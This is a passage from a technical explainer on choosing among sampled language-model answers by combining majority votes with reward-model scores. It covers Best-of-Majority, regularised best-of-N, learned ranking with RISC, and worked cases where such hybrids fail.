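| Reward-weighted vote | 67.5% | 64.4% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 54.9% |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | 70.0% | 69.3% | 56.5% | 82.9% | 77.4% |

All 18 setups on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro showed gains, from 1.1 to 11.4 points. All losses were below one point and occurred on the two easier tests, GSM8K and commonsense questions. The method's lead over reward-weighted voting is less secure, because with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, reward-weighted voting scored higher in five of the nine comparisons on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro.

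### Best-of-Majority

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) drops every answer whose share of the votes is below a threshold α, then returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. In the example pool, a threshold of 25% removes the answer 12, and the method returns 64, which has the highest remaining reward, 0.90.

The filter works because a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about rare answers. Let ε² be the model's average squared error over the generator's responses. An answer with probability p contributes p times its squared error to that average, so the model's error on it is at most ε/√p. Best-of-N may return an answer whose probability is about 1/N, and the error on that answer could be as large as ε√N. The filter keeps this limit fixed as N grows.

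Di and colleagues prove a guarantee for the method's regret, the expected gap in true quality between the best answer and the one returned. Let C be 1 divided by the probability of the correct answer. If α is 3/(4C) and the pool is large enough, then

regret ≤ (reward error on the correct answer) + constant · ε√C

up to logarithmic factors. N doesn't appear in this limit, so adding samples can't make the guarantee worse. For best-of-N, they construct cases where the regret grows in proportion to ε√N until it reaches a constant. Voting can fail in large pools even with perfect scores as weights, if mediocre answers are common enough.

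The guarantee doesn't mean that accuracy rises with every sample, and it can require a very large pool. With ε = 0.02 and a correct answer whose probability is 4%, the theorem requires about 4,400 samples. It also sets the threshold at three quarters of the correct answer's probability. A developer doesn't know that probability, and a threshold set too high removes the correct answer.

Di and colleagues drew 500 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 and scored them with AceMath-7B. Best-of-N solved 83.6% of the problems, voting 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. The best threshold solved five more problems than voting, but Di and colleagues compared thresholds on the test problems. They also gave each answer the average score of its responses, even in best-of-N. Averaging favors an answer with one overrated response over an answer with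 many ordinary ones, so standard best-of-N might have done better. On AIME problems, best-of-N tended to get worse between 100 and 2,000 samples, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady from 200 samples up.

### Regularised best-of-N

The designs so far mostly count matching answers, which rarely works for chat. In 2024, Jinnai and colleagues instead added an MBR term to the reward:

ŷ = arg max over yᵢ of R(x, yᵢ) + β · (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

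The second term penalises responses unlike the rest of the pool. At β = 0 the method is best-of-N, and as β grows it approaches MBR decoding. Suppose one response has a reward of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.2, and another has a reward of 0.8 and an average similarity of 0.6. The method chooses the second response if β is above 0.25.

Jinnai and colleagues drew up to 128 responses from two language models and selected among them with three reward models of that period, measuring similarity with sentence embeddings. They scored the selected responses with Eurus, a stronger reward model, rather than with human raters. The combination beat both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings across general instructions, helpfulness and harmlessness. But the three reward models' scores correlated only weakly with those from Eurus (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 on general instructions),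 so the results don't show how much a better reward model would help. The researchers also used Eurus to choose β, which ranged from 0.05 to 20, though ten example prompts were enough to find a good value.

They also tried penalising improbable responses directly, but this didn't improve on best-of-N in most cases. Rewriting "I will" as "I'll", for example, can change a response's probability a lot without changing its meaning.

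Ichihara and colleagues later wrote the penalty as a Wasserstein distance, which here is the average distance from the chosen response to the pool. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) proposes QAlign, a method that optimises an MBR objective and, unlike best-of-N, has a fixed target distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field, describes newer analyses of how the number of samples, the reward model's accuracy and the original model together determine performance.

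### Learned ranking over voted answers

A developer can also train the rule that combines the signals. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* does this without a neural reward model. Its method, RISC, trains a set of small decision trees to rank the distinct answers in a pool, using five features:

- the length of the answer
- its number of votes, divided by the winner's
- the distance of its embedding from the average of all the answers
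- how far the least typical step strays from the rest of the reasoning
- how many intermediate steps recur in other responses with the same answer

One question asks who wrote the novel *Intensity*. Of 99 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 47 named Stephen King and 42 correctly named Dean Koontz. The answer "King" was also closer to the average answer, so the second and third features both favoured the wrong author. Only the other features could correct the choice.

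On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure subjects, RISC with 18 samples was more accurate than a vote among 99. With 99 samples each, RISC's relative gain in accuracy over the vote was 6.8% on PopQA, 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH-500, or only about two or three percentage points.

The ranking rule's accuracy depends on its training questions. Averaged over pool sizes, RISC scored 59.8% on MATH-500 after training on mathematics, but 52.4% after training on PopQA and 49.9% on HotpotQA. A developer therefore needs labelled training questions similar to those the system will answer in use, as with a hidden-state probe.

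### When a hybrid can't help

Combining votes with reward scores fails when the most common answer is wrong and the reward model also scores it higher than the alternatives. Suppose the four responses that answered 50 had scored 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, and the three that answered 64 had scored 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. Reward-weighted voting, Majority-of-the-Bests and Best-of-Majority would all return 50, because it leads 64 in both votes and scores. Optimal-policy MBR would also return 50 at β = 0.2.

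A reward model may prefer the correct answer, but not strongly enough for it to win a weighted vote. If the generator gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 5%, correct responses need more than eight times as much weight on average to win in a large pool. Best-of-N can do better here if the reward model reliably gives the correct response the top score, because a hybrid may outvote that response or filter it out. Rakhsha and colleagues found that using smaller draws instead of the whole pool hurt most on questions where the rewards were accurate but the generator was rarely right.

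Kuang and colleagues derived weights from the answer key, which gives a sense of how much accuracy could improve through better weighting alone. Those weights raised average accuracy to between 61.7% and 68.4%, still well below the oracle's. On many of the remaining questions, the pool contained a correct response, but neither its score nor its number of votes was enough to identify it.
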